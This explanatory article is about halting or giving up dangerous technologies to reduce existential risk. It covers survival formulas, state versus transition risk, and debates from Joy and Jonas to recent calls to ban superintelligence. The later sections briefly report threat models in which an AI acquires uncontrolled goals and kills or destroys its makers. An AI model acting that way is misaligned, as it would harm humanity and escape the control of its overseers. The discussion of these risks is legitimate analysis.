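# Halting or Giving Up Technology to Reduce Existential Risk

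## What does it mean to halt or give up a technology?

Halting a technology means stopping its development or use, either temporarily or permanently. A society might do this for many reasons, such as cost, cruelty or environmental damage. Since the first atomic bombs, scientists and philosophers have also considered whether to halt technologies because they could end civilization. The usual examples are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, self-replicating molecular machines and artificial intelligence more capable than people.

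If building a machine carries a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity, and the world is safe without it, then anyone who puts survival first should want it left unbuilt. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the revised version of their economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, observe that a growing literature weighs consumption against catastrophe in settings "where stagnation is perfectly safe". But where people already own dangerous technologies, standing still has dangers of its own. Whether a halt helps depends on how those dangers compare with the ones it avoids, and over how long a period.

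### Catastrophe, hazard and survival

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes two such losses that people could survive, a worldwide collapse from which civilization never recovers and a dystopia from which it never escapes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier compared humanity to a single person in *Existential Risks*. He counted death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison as terminal outcomes for a person, and defined existential risks as those whose outcome would be terminal for humanity as a whole.

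*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines existential catastrophe more narrowly than Ord does, counting only extinction and a loss of human welfare as complete as extinction. The difference matters a good deal for halts, because a civilization that gave up invention for good and lived on in modest comfort might have suffered a catastrophe by Ord's definition but not by this one.

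The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. It can rise as weapons spread and fall as defences improve. Summing it over a stretch of time gives the cumulative risk, and the probability of survival follows from that. If δ(s) is the hazard rate at time s, R(t) the cumulative risk up to time t, and S(t) the probability that civilization survives until then:

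R(t) = ∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds

S(t) = e^(−R(t))

The probability of survival is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the cumulative risk. The formula is exponential because chances of survival multiply. To survive two centuries, civilization must survive the first and then the second, and multiplying powers of e adds their exponents.

If the hazard rate is a constant 1% a century, the cumulative risk over 10,000 years (100 centuries) is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the probability of survival is e^(−1), or about 37%. Over 100,000 years, the cumulative risk is 10 and the probability of survival is about one in 22,000. (Cumulative risk can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.) If the rate instead starts at 1% and halves every century, the cumulative risk never reaches 2% and the probability of survival stays above 98%. More generally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that civilization has some chance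 of an unlimited future only if cumulative risk stays finite, which roughly means that the world must eventually keep growing safer. Their hazard rate covers only human-made catastrophes, but the arithmetic is the same with natural ones added.

The formula also puts one-time and ongoing risks on the same scale. A one-time 10% chance of catastrophe adds about 0.105 to cumulative risk, as much as a 1% risk per century adds over about a thousand years. The first is a transition risk, which comes from moving to a new condition, and the second is a state risk, which grows with the time spent in a condition.

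### Scope, length and means

Ord opens his first chapter with a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined planetary civilizations that survive their dangerous period because they "place limits on what may and what must not be done". The phrase doesn't specify what is limited, for how long, or by whom, and actual proposals differ on all three.

A halt can cover one technology, a field such as synthetic biology, or technical progress in general. A narrow halt leaves the economy running, and people turn to substitutes. The forum essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of nuclear power. The movement against it did not explicitly favour coal, but pressure for economic growth continued, and the delay resulted in more coal. The essay gives no figures for the size of this effect, but the example shows that advocates of a narrow halt have to explain what people will do instead.

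Some advocates favour differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that increase safety. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Stagnation, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner define it, instead means that the level of all technology, protective or dangerous, stays fixed for ever. They argue that faster progress usually lowers cumulative risk if it is balanced across all technologies. But they grant that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the danger from pandemics more than speeding or slowing all research would. Their case against stagnation is therefore compatible with halting particular technologies.

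Efforts to restrain a technology range in length from a slowdown, to a pause (a halt meant to end on a set date or when some condition is met), to a permanent ban. People often confuse these. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists common objections to slowing AI, including the question of whether the plan is to "build powerful AI never and die when the Earth is eaten by the sun" and the complaint that slowing is futile because everyone would probably just die a few years later. The first objection applies only to a permanent ban, and the second only to a delay that achieves nothing while it lasts.

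Under the survival formula, a ten-year pause at a hazard rate of 1% a century adds about a tenth of a percentage point of risk, provided that everything afterwards happens the same way, ten years later. The pause reduces total risk if those years cut the danger of the next step by more than that. But if the hazard rate stays at 1% a century for ever, the probability of survival goes to zero. Over an unlimited future, avoiding an initial danger cannot make up for this unless the alternative also offered no chance of long-term survival.

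People may also support a pause for reasons that have little to do with survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, suggests a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space, and clauses that would make major treaties lapse unless governments reauthorize them. The purpose is to postpone irreversible decisions so that people make them better. This reasoning does not support a permanent ban and, if anything, counts against one, since a ban that nobody could lift would be another irreversible decision made early.

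A researcher can refuse to work on a technology, a profession can adopt a norm against it, a state can outlaw it, and states can bind one another by treaty. Personal refusal requires nobody else's agreement, but it stops the technology only if no one else takes the job. A global treaty could stop it everywhere, but it would require inspection and some way of dealing with those who cheat. An argument that a scientist would be complicit if she helped build a weapon does not establish that a government should imprison colleagues who disagree.

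The force of an objection also depends on the kind of halt proposed. Another item on the AI Impacts list is that nobody could convince AI professors of the danger, let alone a large share of humanity. This is a serious problem for a professional norm, which works only on people who accept it. A law can bind people who remain unconvinced, but passing it still requires convincing enough of the right people.

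The three scopes, three lengths and four means named above give thirty-six kinds of halt, and it is easy to argue for one kind and draw a conclusion about another. The forum essay *Longtermists Should Worry About AI Not Being Developed* warns that global pauses on AI research are risky because they make stagnation more likely. Most of its argument, however, concerns a humanity that never develops advanced AI. It also assumes that without AI the other great projects, such as interstellar settlement and defence against asteroids, would stall too. The essay therefore moves from one field to all progress, and from a pause to a permanent halt. Both steps could be right, but each needs its own evidence. For the first, the essay falls back on the weaker claim that success without AI is possible but so unlikely as to be practically infeasible. For the second, it gives no evidence that pauses tend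 to become permanent.

### Stagnation by choice and by drift

The widest and longest halt is lasting stagnation, in which technology stays far below what is possible, with no realistic prospect of progress resuming. This could happen without anyone choosing it or passing laws against any technology. If the world population kept falling, there would eventually be fewer researchers to find new ideas. And if each discovery took more work than the last, even a steady number of researchers would make less and less progress. Either process could bring technology close to a standstill.

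Two civilizations with the same technologies, institutions and hazard rate have the same chance of survival, whether they chose to stop developing technology or stopped because they had too few researchers. But a deliberate halt can be selective. People can keep improving vaccines while forbidding work on pathogens, whereas a general shortage of researchers affects both. A deliberate halt is also easier to reverse, because a legislature can repeal a ban quickly, while a shrunken population would need generations to recover, if it recovered at all.

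Relinquishment is the deliberate decision not to develop or use a technology that people could develop. One disadvantage compared with drift, in which progress slows of its own accord, is that relinquishment needs enforcement. It usually has opponents who can and want to go ahead, and someone has to restrain them for as long as the decision stands. Evidence of drift would therefore be of very little use in judging whether a ban could hold, and worries about a shrinking research workforce are not a reason to oppose banning one class of experiments.

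*Longtermists Should Worry About AI Not Being Developed* calls a "deliberate or accidental" failure to build advanced AI a serious moral failure. The loss might be the same size in both cases, but a principle for choosing applies only to the deliberate failure, because only that is something a person or a government could choose.

### Maxipok and the decision to stand still

The best-known principle of this kind is maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people acting on impartial concern for the good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome". An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

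Deliberate stagnation is a useful test of maxipok because it separates survival from success. Suppose humanity can either build a technology that has a 10% chance of causing extinction and otherwise leads to a splendid future, or give up progress for good, which we assume is safe for a very long time. The result under maxipok depends on whether the stagnant world counts as OK. If it does, maxipok favours halting, because the chance of an OK outcome is 100% rather than 90%, no matter how good the splendid future would be. If the stagnant world counts as a catastrophe, maxipok favours building, because the chance of an OK outcome is 90% rather than 0%. Building would still be favoured in that case if the chance of extinction were 99%.

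*Longtermists Should Worry About AI Not Being Developed* describes a case relevant to maxipok, though it doesn't use the term. Humanity forgoes advanced AI out of fear, lives on Earth for another 100,000 years about as well as people live now, and then dies in a volcanic eruption or an asteroid strike, having realized a billionth of the possible value (an illustrative figure, not an estimate). With numbers like these, stagnation is almost as great a loss as extinction, leaving aside the question of whose values define the loss. The essay therefore classes it as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. That seems too quick, because Ord writes of a failed world "with no way back", and people who decline to invent things but could start again next year still have a way back. They lose their potential only if the choice becomes irreversible.

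Maxipok still ignores smaller losses, even if stagnation is reclassified as an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical future in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice because it reduces the risk of extinction. But other dangers aside, the expected value of the future is 99% of its full value without the government and 95% with it. Nobody would call a 5% loss an existential catastrophe, so maxipok ignores it and picks the worse option. A ban on dangerous research could involve the same tradeoff if enforcing it required such a government.

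Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a few bad verdicts aren't enough to reject it. He also said the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. On the billionth figure, permanent and total stagnation would be among the very bad ones, and the rule could handle it. But most halts that anyone might actually adopt would cost a few years of progress or some measure of freedom, which puts them somewhere in between.

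## How do state risk and transition risk differ?

Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using the terms state risk and step risk. Ord adopted it in *The Precipice*, replacing "step" with "transition". The idea is a little older. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, points to a 2013 piece by Nick Beckstead.

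State risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, and it adds up until the condition changes. Asteroids are a clear example. As long as nobody can deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen.

To illustrate transition risk, suppose engineers are about to switch on a new machine that will either kill everyone on the first day or work safely ever after. Nobody is in danger from it until it is switched on, so waiting fifty years adds no risk from the machine. Waiting makes the machine safer only if somebody uses the time to find out what could go wrong.

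### What each kind implies for speed

State risk gives a reason to leave the dangerous state sooner. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) plots humanity's probability of survival over time on a logarithmic scale, where a constant state risk appears as a straight downward slope and a transition risk as a sudden vertical drop. Reducing state risk early helps more than making the same reduction later. If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and a measure halves it now, the probability of surviving the next thousand years is about 61%. If the measure is delayed by two hundred years, the probability is about 55%, and matching the 61% would require cutting the hazard rate to 0.0375% instead of 0.05%.

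Transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait. The EA Forum entry finds no presumption for or against postponing a transition or prolonging it. Some transitions go better if people have longer to prepare, while others would be most dangerous when half finished.

The date of a transition can still matter even if its risk is fixed. Suppose a transition carries a 10% risk of extinction and leaves the hazard rate unchanged at 0.1% a year. The probability that civilization still exists in a thousand years is the same whether the transition happens now or in a century. But the expected lifespan of civilization is about 900 years if the transition happens now and about 910 if it happens in a century, because the drop in survival comes later. If the transition never happens, the expected lifespan is 1,000 years. Sandberg suggests that we may want to put off such transitions indefinitely.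 But he thinks a risky transition that lowers state risk should come earlier, as long as that doesn't make the transition worse.

Andy Fitch, introducing an interview with Ord, asked which risks we have to address "as quickly as possible, and which as carefully as possible". Being careful is good advice for a transition, but people easily take it to mean going slowly, and whether that helps depends on the transition.

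### The break-even time

Most arguments about halting involve both kinds of risk at once. People could make a dangerous transition to a safer state, or stay where they are and put up with the dangers there. Suppose the transition carries a one-off risk p and leads to complete safety, while staying put carries a constant hazard rate h per year. The probability of surviving the transition is 1 − p. The probability of surviving T years without it is e^(−hT). The two are equal when

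e^(−hT) = 1 − p

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = −ln(1 − p) / h

With p at 10% and h at 0.1% a year, T is 0.105 divided by 0.001, or about 105 years. A society that stays put for less than 105 years runs a smaller risk than one that makes the transition, and a society that stays put for longer runs a larger one. Other values give very different break-even times:

| Risk of the transition | Hazard 0.01% a year | Hazard 0.1% a year | Hazard 1% a year |
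|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| 10% | 1,050 years | 105 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 6,930 years | 693 years | 69 years |

The formula compares going ahead with not going ahead at all, over a given horizon, so these figures don't show how long a society should wait before going ahead. A society that waits 105 years and then makes the same transition faces both risks, so its probability of survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, compared with 90% if it had gone ahead at once. If the transition is going to happen anyway, and waiting doesn't make it safer, every year of waiting lowers the probability of survival.

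The result also depends on the new state being safe. If some hazard remains after the transition, h in the formula must be replaced by the difference between the old hazard rate and the new one. With a remaining hazard of 0.05% a year, the break-even time in the example doubles to about 211 years. With 0.09% it is over a thousand years, and if the new state is as dangerous as the old one, the transition never makes up for the risk it adds.

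The hazard rate h is also unlikely to stay constant. It might fall during a halt, for instance because governments get better at avoiding war. If it starts at 0.1% a year and halves every fifty years, the cumulative risk of staying put forever is only about 7%, so staying is always safer than a transition with a 10% risk. If it doubles every fifty years, perhaps because existing weapons spread to more countries, the cumulative risk reaches 10% after about 65 years. Comparing the two risks therefore requires some idea of how h will change as well as an estimate of its current value, and the change is harder to know.

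Finally, waiting might lower p. If ten years of safety research would cut the transition risk from 10% to 5%, waiting those ten years would raise the overall probability of survival from 90% to about 94%, even with the 1% risk of the wait. This is the usual argument for a pause, and its strength depends on how fast the research reduces that transition risk.

The comparison also makes sense only if p and h measure the same kind of loss. Two people who accept the same forecasts can disagree completely about a halt if they count different losses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He takes a person-affecting view and considers people who already exist, nearly all of whom will die within a century unless medicine improves a great deal. If the new technology would remove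 a person's 1% annual chance of dying, a 10% risk breaks even after 11 years. For humanity as a whole, ordinary deaths are not an existential catastrophe, so h may be far smaller and the break-even time far longer.

### Cases that are partly both

The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition that created a state risk. In his interview with Fitch, Ord describes the atomic bomb as the point where the risks humanity posed to itself rose above the natural background. The danger has continued since, rising and falling with relations between the great powers. Ord guesses that ruling out great-power war would remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century.

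A halt before 1945 could have prevented the danger from nuclear weapons. Today, a halt on new technology would leave those weapons in place, and could prolong the danger if a later invention would have made them harmless. To reduce the risk by giving up technology, states would now have to dismantle weapons they already have. For new inventions too, the risk from continuing to have a technology may exceed the risk from introducing it. If a technology carries a 1% risk when it is introduced and adds 0.05% each year afterward, the cumulative later risk exceeds the initial risk after about twenty years.

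Engineered pathogens are hard to classify because the risk is taken many times. Suppose that laboratories carry out a thousand dangerous experiments a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Together they produce a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year. A scientist deciding whether to run one experiment faces a transition risk, while a government deciding whether to permit the whole field faces a state risk. Sandberg builds his simplest survival curve similarly, multiplying the rate of disasters by the chance that each one is fatal. Banning the experiments would remove this source of hazard, but not the knowledge already gained from them.

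The EA Forum entry suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest case of transition risk. This fits if someone builds one superintelligent system whose goals settle the outcome for good. It fits less well if many developers keep releasing more capable systems, and each release brings a new chance of disaster. The danger would then grow with time, as with the experiments, until someone found a lasting way to control the systems. How well the label fits depends on how many times people have to avoid disaster, and on whether an early success protects them from later failures.

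One transition may also just lead to another. Whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, might arrive before other forms of advanced AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk is unclear after adding a second transition from emulations to AI. For example, two transitions with a 6% risk each carry a combined risk of nearly 12%, which is worse than a single transition at 10%.

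In other cases the risk depends on the speed of the transition, and a delay can change that speed. If computer hardware keeps improving while AI software stands still, the first advanced AI systems will have a large surplus of computing power, known as a hardware overhang. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom expects this to make the transition faster, leaving people less time to respond, and to make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. Small projects, which are less likely to be safety-conscious, would also have a better chance of getting there first. The one advantage he sees is that a single power would be more likely to end up in charge, avoiding conflict between rivals. A pause that covered software but not chips could therefore make the eventual transition more abrupt. Hurrying can also be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose growth models generally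 favour acceleration, make an exception for cases where acceleration directly contributes to the risk.

### Is most present risk of the transition kind?

The EA Forum entry argues that most existential risk probably comes from transitions. Natural risks tend to be state risks, while human-made risks tend to be transition risks and make up a much larger share of the total. The entry takes these shares from Ord, who puts the probability of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, with most of that coming from AI.

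The first step of this argument is weak because nuclear weapons are human-made yet mostly a state risk, and engineered pathogens may be too. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on Ord's high estimate of the danger from AI and on the assumption that this danger comes from a single transition that people either survive or don't. Sandberg is more inclined to treat new dangerous technologies as adding to state risk, with transition risks possibly added in the future.

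Whether a risk looks like a state risk or a transition risk also depends on the timescale. Ord told Fitch that he pictures the precipice as a narrow ledge humanity is walking along, rather than a cliff it can pull back from. He believes this is the most dangerous period humanity will ever face. Over a long enough timescale, the whole walk is a single transition, but for the people on the ledge, every further minute carries some danger, as with a state risk. Whether they should stop depends on whether standing still is safer than walking, and on how long they can stand there.

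According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also thought that transition risk dominates, because he judged the state risks of the period before AI to be low compared with the risk of the transition to AI. The notes include an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, but nobody has seen any sign of another civilization. So at least one step between the formation of a star and the spread of a civilization through space must almost always fail. That step could lie in our past, since life may hardly ever begin. But some ways of reasoning from our own existence suggest that it lies ahead, because we would be less likely to find ourselves at this stage if few civilizations ever reached it. An AI that destroyed its makers and then colonized the universe would be as visible as they would have been, so it can't explain why we see no sign of anyone.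 Amodei therefore puts more weight on other dangers, especially those that come before AI.

Readers of the notes replied that an AI could destroy a civilization without leaving its planet. One added that the known risks before AI don't look nearly deadly enough to be the filter, which makes it more likely that the filter is behind us. Even if Amodei is right, her argument is about when the danger comes and doesn't show that it grows the longer we wait. A disastrous transition to some technology other than AI would explain just as well why we see no alien civilizations.

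If Bostrom is right that state risk is low, the break-even time is long, which favours a longer halt than one might expect. This judgment is a large part of why he thinks fast progress in computer hardware is undesirable. If state risk is high, the break-even time is shorter, but only to the extent that the new technology would remove the hazard. An AI that prevented nuclear war would remove it, but one that left arsenals and rivalries unchanged would add a new risk to the old one.

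## Who has argued for giving up dangerous technologies, and how were they answered?

The best-known modern case for relinquishment came from Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer manufacturer Sun Microsystems, who had spent his career building software and microprocessors. Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that people should not pursue some kinds of knowledge, because using them safely would require everyone to behave well forever.

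### Joy's argument

Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which here means building machines molecule by molecule. He thought these fields were different from others because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single engineered virus could multiply into billions. For the most extreme case, he quoted nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's description of artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

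Building nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy expected the new technologies to require neither big facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone would be enough to use them. The power to cause mass destruction would then pass from a few governments to small groups and even individuals.

The number of people matters because even very rare malice adds up. Suppose a million people could each end civilization, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so each year. The total risk would be about 0.1% a year. With only a thousand such people, it would be a thousand times lower.

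Joy considered two alternatives to giving up dangerous technologies. One was to settle space, but most people would stay on Earth, and he suspected that the settlers would take their problems with them. The other was to build defences. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a system might attack the biosphere, as immune systems sometimes attack the body, and that nobody could build adequate defences in time. Since people can copy ideas freely once they are out, he thought the only realistic course was to hold back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

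He never listed what that would cover. He wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies within the three fields, thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, and hoped a wide public discussion would settle the rest. He also wanted states to abolish nuclear weapons, or at least keep no more than 100 worldwide, which he believed would remove the threat of extinction from nuclear war. He gave no end date. He wanted to stop because he thought dangerous knowledge cannot be taken back, and that reason doesn't weaken with time, so the halt he had in mind looks permanent.

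Joy's main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which treaties against biological and chemical weapons later reinforced. He argued that creating these weapons would have taken enormous effort, but terrorists and hostile states could then have copied them easily, so the country was safer without developing them. His cautionary example was the atomic bomb. Physicists began work on it because they feared Hitler would get one first, but they continued after Germany surrendered. The United Nations received a plan for international control in 1946, but its members never adopted it.

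The example of biological weapons only partly supports Joy's argument. Governments gave up the weapons, but biologists kept studying the same organisms for medicine. Joy wanted to restrict the knowledge itself, and he admitted that military and commercial work in his three fields can't be neatly separated. Checking compliance would therefore mean inspecting private companies on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy.

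### Kurzweil, More and the problem of small groups

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had set off Joy's worries in a 1998 conversation, accepted most of Joy's premises. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, but he rejected giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology could not be cancelled like a single project, because it results from a trend towards smaller parts throughout technology and many groups pursue it for different reasons. He also argued that abandoning such a field would deny treatments to the sick and drive the work underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on it.

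Kurzweil favoured what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, which rules out particular designs. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could replicate in a natural environment. Another proposal was to ban replicating machines that carry their own instructions. Under the "broadcast architecture", each machine would have to get its instructions from a secure central server, whose operator could stop unwanted copying.

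Max More, a philosopher and co-founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, was more hostile. His reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calls relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He thought a partial halt would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to everyone else. He wanted open societies to develop the technology faster so that they would have the best defences.

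Both men assumed that reckless developers would carry on without the responsible ones. This is plausible for a rival state with its own scientists, but much less so for a small group, which may be able to copy a discovery that it could never have made. Joy's account of biological weapons depends on this difference. If terrorists rely on research from well-funded laboratories, stopping the laboratories also stops the terrorists, even without their agreement.

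Kurzweil's point about miniaturization is a stronger objection to Joy's proposal. If the dangerous knowledge is a by-product of thousands of ordinary projects, preventing it means stopping many of those projects too. Joy would have had to accept a much wider halt than he described or identify a small set of discoveries that make the difference between a safe field and a deadly one, and he did neither.

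Fine-grained relinquishment doesn't solve the problem of small groups either, because it mainly protects against accidents. A malicious group would leave out the safeguard, and More conceded that less cautious developers would refuse even narrow rules. Kurzweil acknowledged that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, at least until nanotechnology can replace DNA in carrying a cell's instructions. More set genetic engineering aside as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. But in Kurzweil's summary of Joy's fears, engineered pathogens are the first danger to arrive, and college laboratories could make them.

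The remaining option is defence, for which Kurzweil's test case was the computer virus, another man-made thing that copies itself. Defences against viruses had kept the damage below 0.1% of the benefit from computers and networks. He expected fewer people to release deadlier replicators, and the response to them to be far stronger. But the defenders of computer networks learned from a long series of attacks that did limited damage, and owners can replace an infected machine. Defenders might not get that practice against a pathogen able to end civilization. Low average damage is also little comfort if it comes from a small chance of losing everything.

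More would have opposed relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time, which the new technologies might end, and he thought survival alone was an inadequate goal. People who share his concern for those already alive will think a halt does some harm from the first day, much as Bostrom does when he compares superintelligence to surgery. This concern is a reason to weigh the harm a halt would do, but it doesn't affect how many people could misuse a pathogen.

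### Jonas and the worse prognosis

Before Joy picked out particular technologies, the philosopher Hans Jonas had looked for a rule that would apply to any of them. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1973) argued that earlier moral thinkers could concentrate on the near effects of an action because human power did not reach much further. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, accumulate, and often cannot be undone, and people's ability to predict them lags behind their ability to cause them. He concluded that people have a duty to find out what they are doing and to restrain themselves where they remain ignorant.

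In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979, Hans Jonas argued that when humanity itself is at stake, decisions should give the worse prognosis precedence over the better one. The rule rests on a principle that Theis (2019), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, summarizes as acting so that the effects are compatible with the permanence of true life on earth. Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear". According to Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, scholars generally regard the book as the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious threat can justify restraint before the evidence is complete.

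Suppose nine experts predict that a new technology will cure most diseases, and a tenth predicts that it will cause extinction. Someone weighing risks and benefits would ask how likely the tenth expert is to be right. Under Jonas's rule, the tenth prediction is enough reason to reject the technology, as long as it is a serious one. He thought that people now alive had a duty to ensure the survival of the species, not just a prudent interest in it, so they had no right to gamble with it for the sake of a better life.

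The rule can make it hard to learn from experience. Jonas wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", in a passage that appears in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, and that it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards if things turned out well. This is fair to the alarmists, but it also means that a good outcome cannot show whether the alarm was necessary. A society that gives up a technology whenever someone makes a credible prediction of disaster may never find out which predictions were wrong.

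A bigger difficulty is that halting a technology can have a terrible prognosis too. A society that gives up a branch of biology for fear of engineered pathogens may have no vaccine when a natural pathogen arrives. In the break-even calculation, both the transition and the wait could end in extinction, and they differ only in how likely that is. Because the rule ignores probabilities, it favours a halt only where the halt itself poses no serious threat to humanity.

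Jonas was prepared to accept large sacrifices, and Dinneen describes his book as a call for austerity. Some readers have taken the book's remarks about a possible need for tyranny, and for deceiving the public, as a political programme. Dinneen reads these remarks as part of the heuristics of fear, meant to frighten people into changing course while they still have a choice.

### Persson and Savulescu on power and morality

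In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu published a paper about cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs, implants or genetic changes that make people think better. Their critic John Harris lists the steps of their argument in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*: it is easier to do great harm than equal good; scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would accelerate, lets ever smaller groups harm millions; and a population as large as the Earth's is bound to contain a few people who want to.

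Harris thought it was absurd to claim that harming people is easier than helping them. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that most drivers could kill several people any day by steering into a crowd, but hardly ever have the chance to save as many. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and eradicating it took a ten-year programme in every country, but someone with a stock of the virus could start a global epidemic by releasing it at major airports. They compared a human life to a house of cards, which stays up only while nearly all the cards are in place and falls if anyone removes one.

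The examples make the asymmetry convincing for a person acting alone. They don't show that harm will prevail overall, because the people who prevent it are far more numerous and can organize. Persson and Savulescu mention pilots, doctors and chefs, who could kill many people. Laws and security measures discourage them from abusing their position. Joy doubted that such measures could still work when millions of people have the means to kill everyone.

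In 2008 the two philosophers claimed that scientific progress is harmful in one respect, because it makes the misuse of weapons more likely, but they declined to say whether it is harmful on balance. In a later paper they speculated that it had become harmful on balance around the middle of the twentieth century, when it first provided the means to make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, and that it would remain so for as long as people could not handle those means responsibly. Even so, they did not call for a halt to science. They wanted researchers to look urgently for biological treatments that would make people more altruistic and just, and they thought it would hardly be consistent to hold back the science that might produce them.

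Elizabeth Fenton had already challenged them on this point in *The perils of failing to enhance*. She found it hard not to read the 2008 paper as a case for slowing science until moral enhancement was better understood, but slowing science would delay moral enhancement too. She also objected to their estimate of the benefits. They had compared scientific advances to a lottery with a 2% chance of a small gain and a 1% chance of losing everything. Fenton answered that the gain is small only for those who already live well, and that people facing disease, disability or crop failure could gain a great deal. Finally, she argued that refusing enhancement could itself threaten survival, since more capable scientists might find a way to stop climate change when others could not.

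Her point about the size of the gains carries less weight if a catastrophe would kill everyone, including the sick and hungry people the technology is meant to help. Her point about climate change is harder to answer, because it means that giving up technology could also threaten survival. But it supports speeding up work on clean energy, which can be done while holding back work on pathogens.

Moral enhancement would also have to reach nearly everyone who could do harm. In the example with a million people, a treatment that made a random 90% of them harmless would cut the hazard rate from 0.1% a year to 0.01%. If people could refuse the treatment and most of the malicious ones did, the rate would hardly change. Fenton says that Persson and Savulescu endorsed compulsory treatment, which would avoid this problem but require a government with power over everyone's character.

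### Recent calls to ban superintelligence

The most prominent recent proposals concern superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a worldwide ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe developers who train AI systems with present methods cannot control what goals the systems acquire, and that a superintelligence built this way would kill everyone. Unlike Joy, they don't think the danger depends on a malicious group getting the technology, because they expect even the most careful company to cause the same disaster. If they are right, More's complaint about disarming the responsible does not apply, since nobody would be safer if responsible people had the technology.

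They want an international treaty to stop the development of more capable AI, with monitoring of the chips used to train it. The ban would have no end date, but it need not be permanent. Their prediction is about systems built with anything like today's techniques and understanding, so a large enough advance in understanding would remove the reason for the ban.

Their view of the risk largely explains why they would accept a very long wait. With a transition risk of 99% and a hazard rate of 0.1% a year from waiting, the break-even time is about 4,600 years, compared with 105 years for a transition risk of 10%. Even if the hazard rate is 1% a year, the break-even time for a 99% transition risk is about 460 years. Anyone who opposes the ban on grounds of survival therefore has to dispute their estimate of the risk or show that waiting is extraordinarily dangerous.

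In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement with a more limited demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in (full text in Hardin's 2026 press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among its supporters. More than 65,000 people had signed by the time the institute published its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* that same month.

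This wording sets minimum conditions for lifting the ban but doesn't commit anyone to lifting it once both hold, and the signatories seem to want different things. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, spoke of what scientists must work out to advance safely towards superintelligence. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral and completely unnecessary. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Such a demand amounts to a pause unless developers can never meet it, in which case the ban is permanent.

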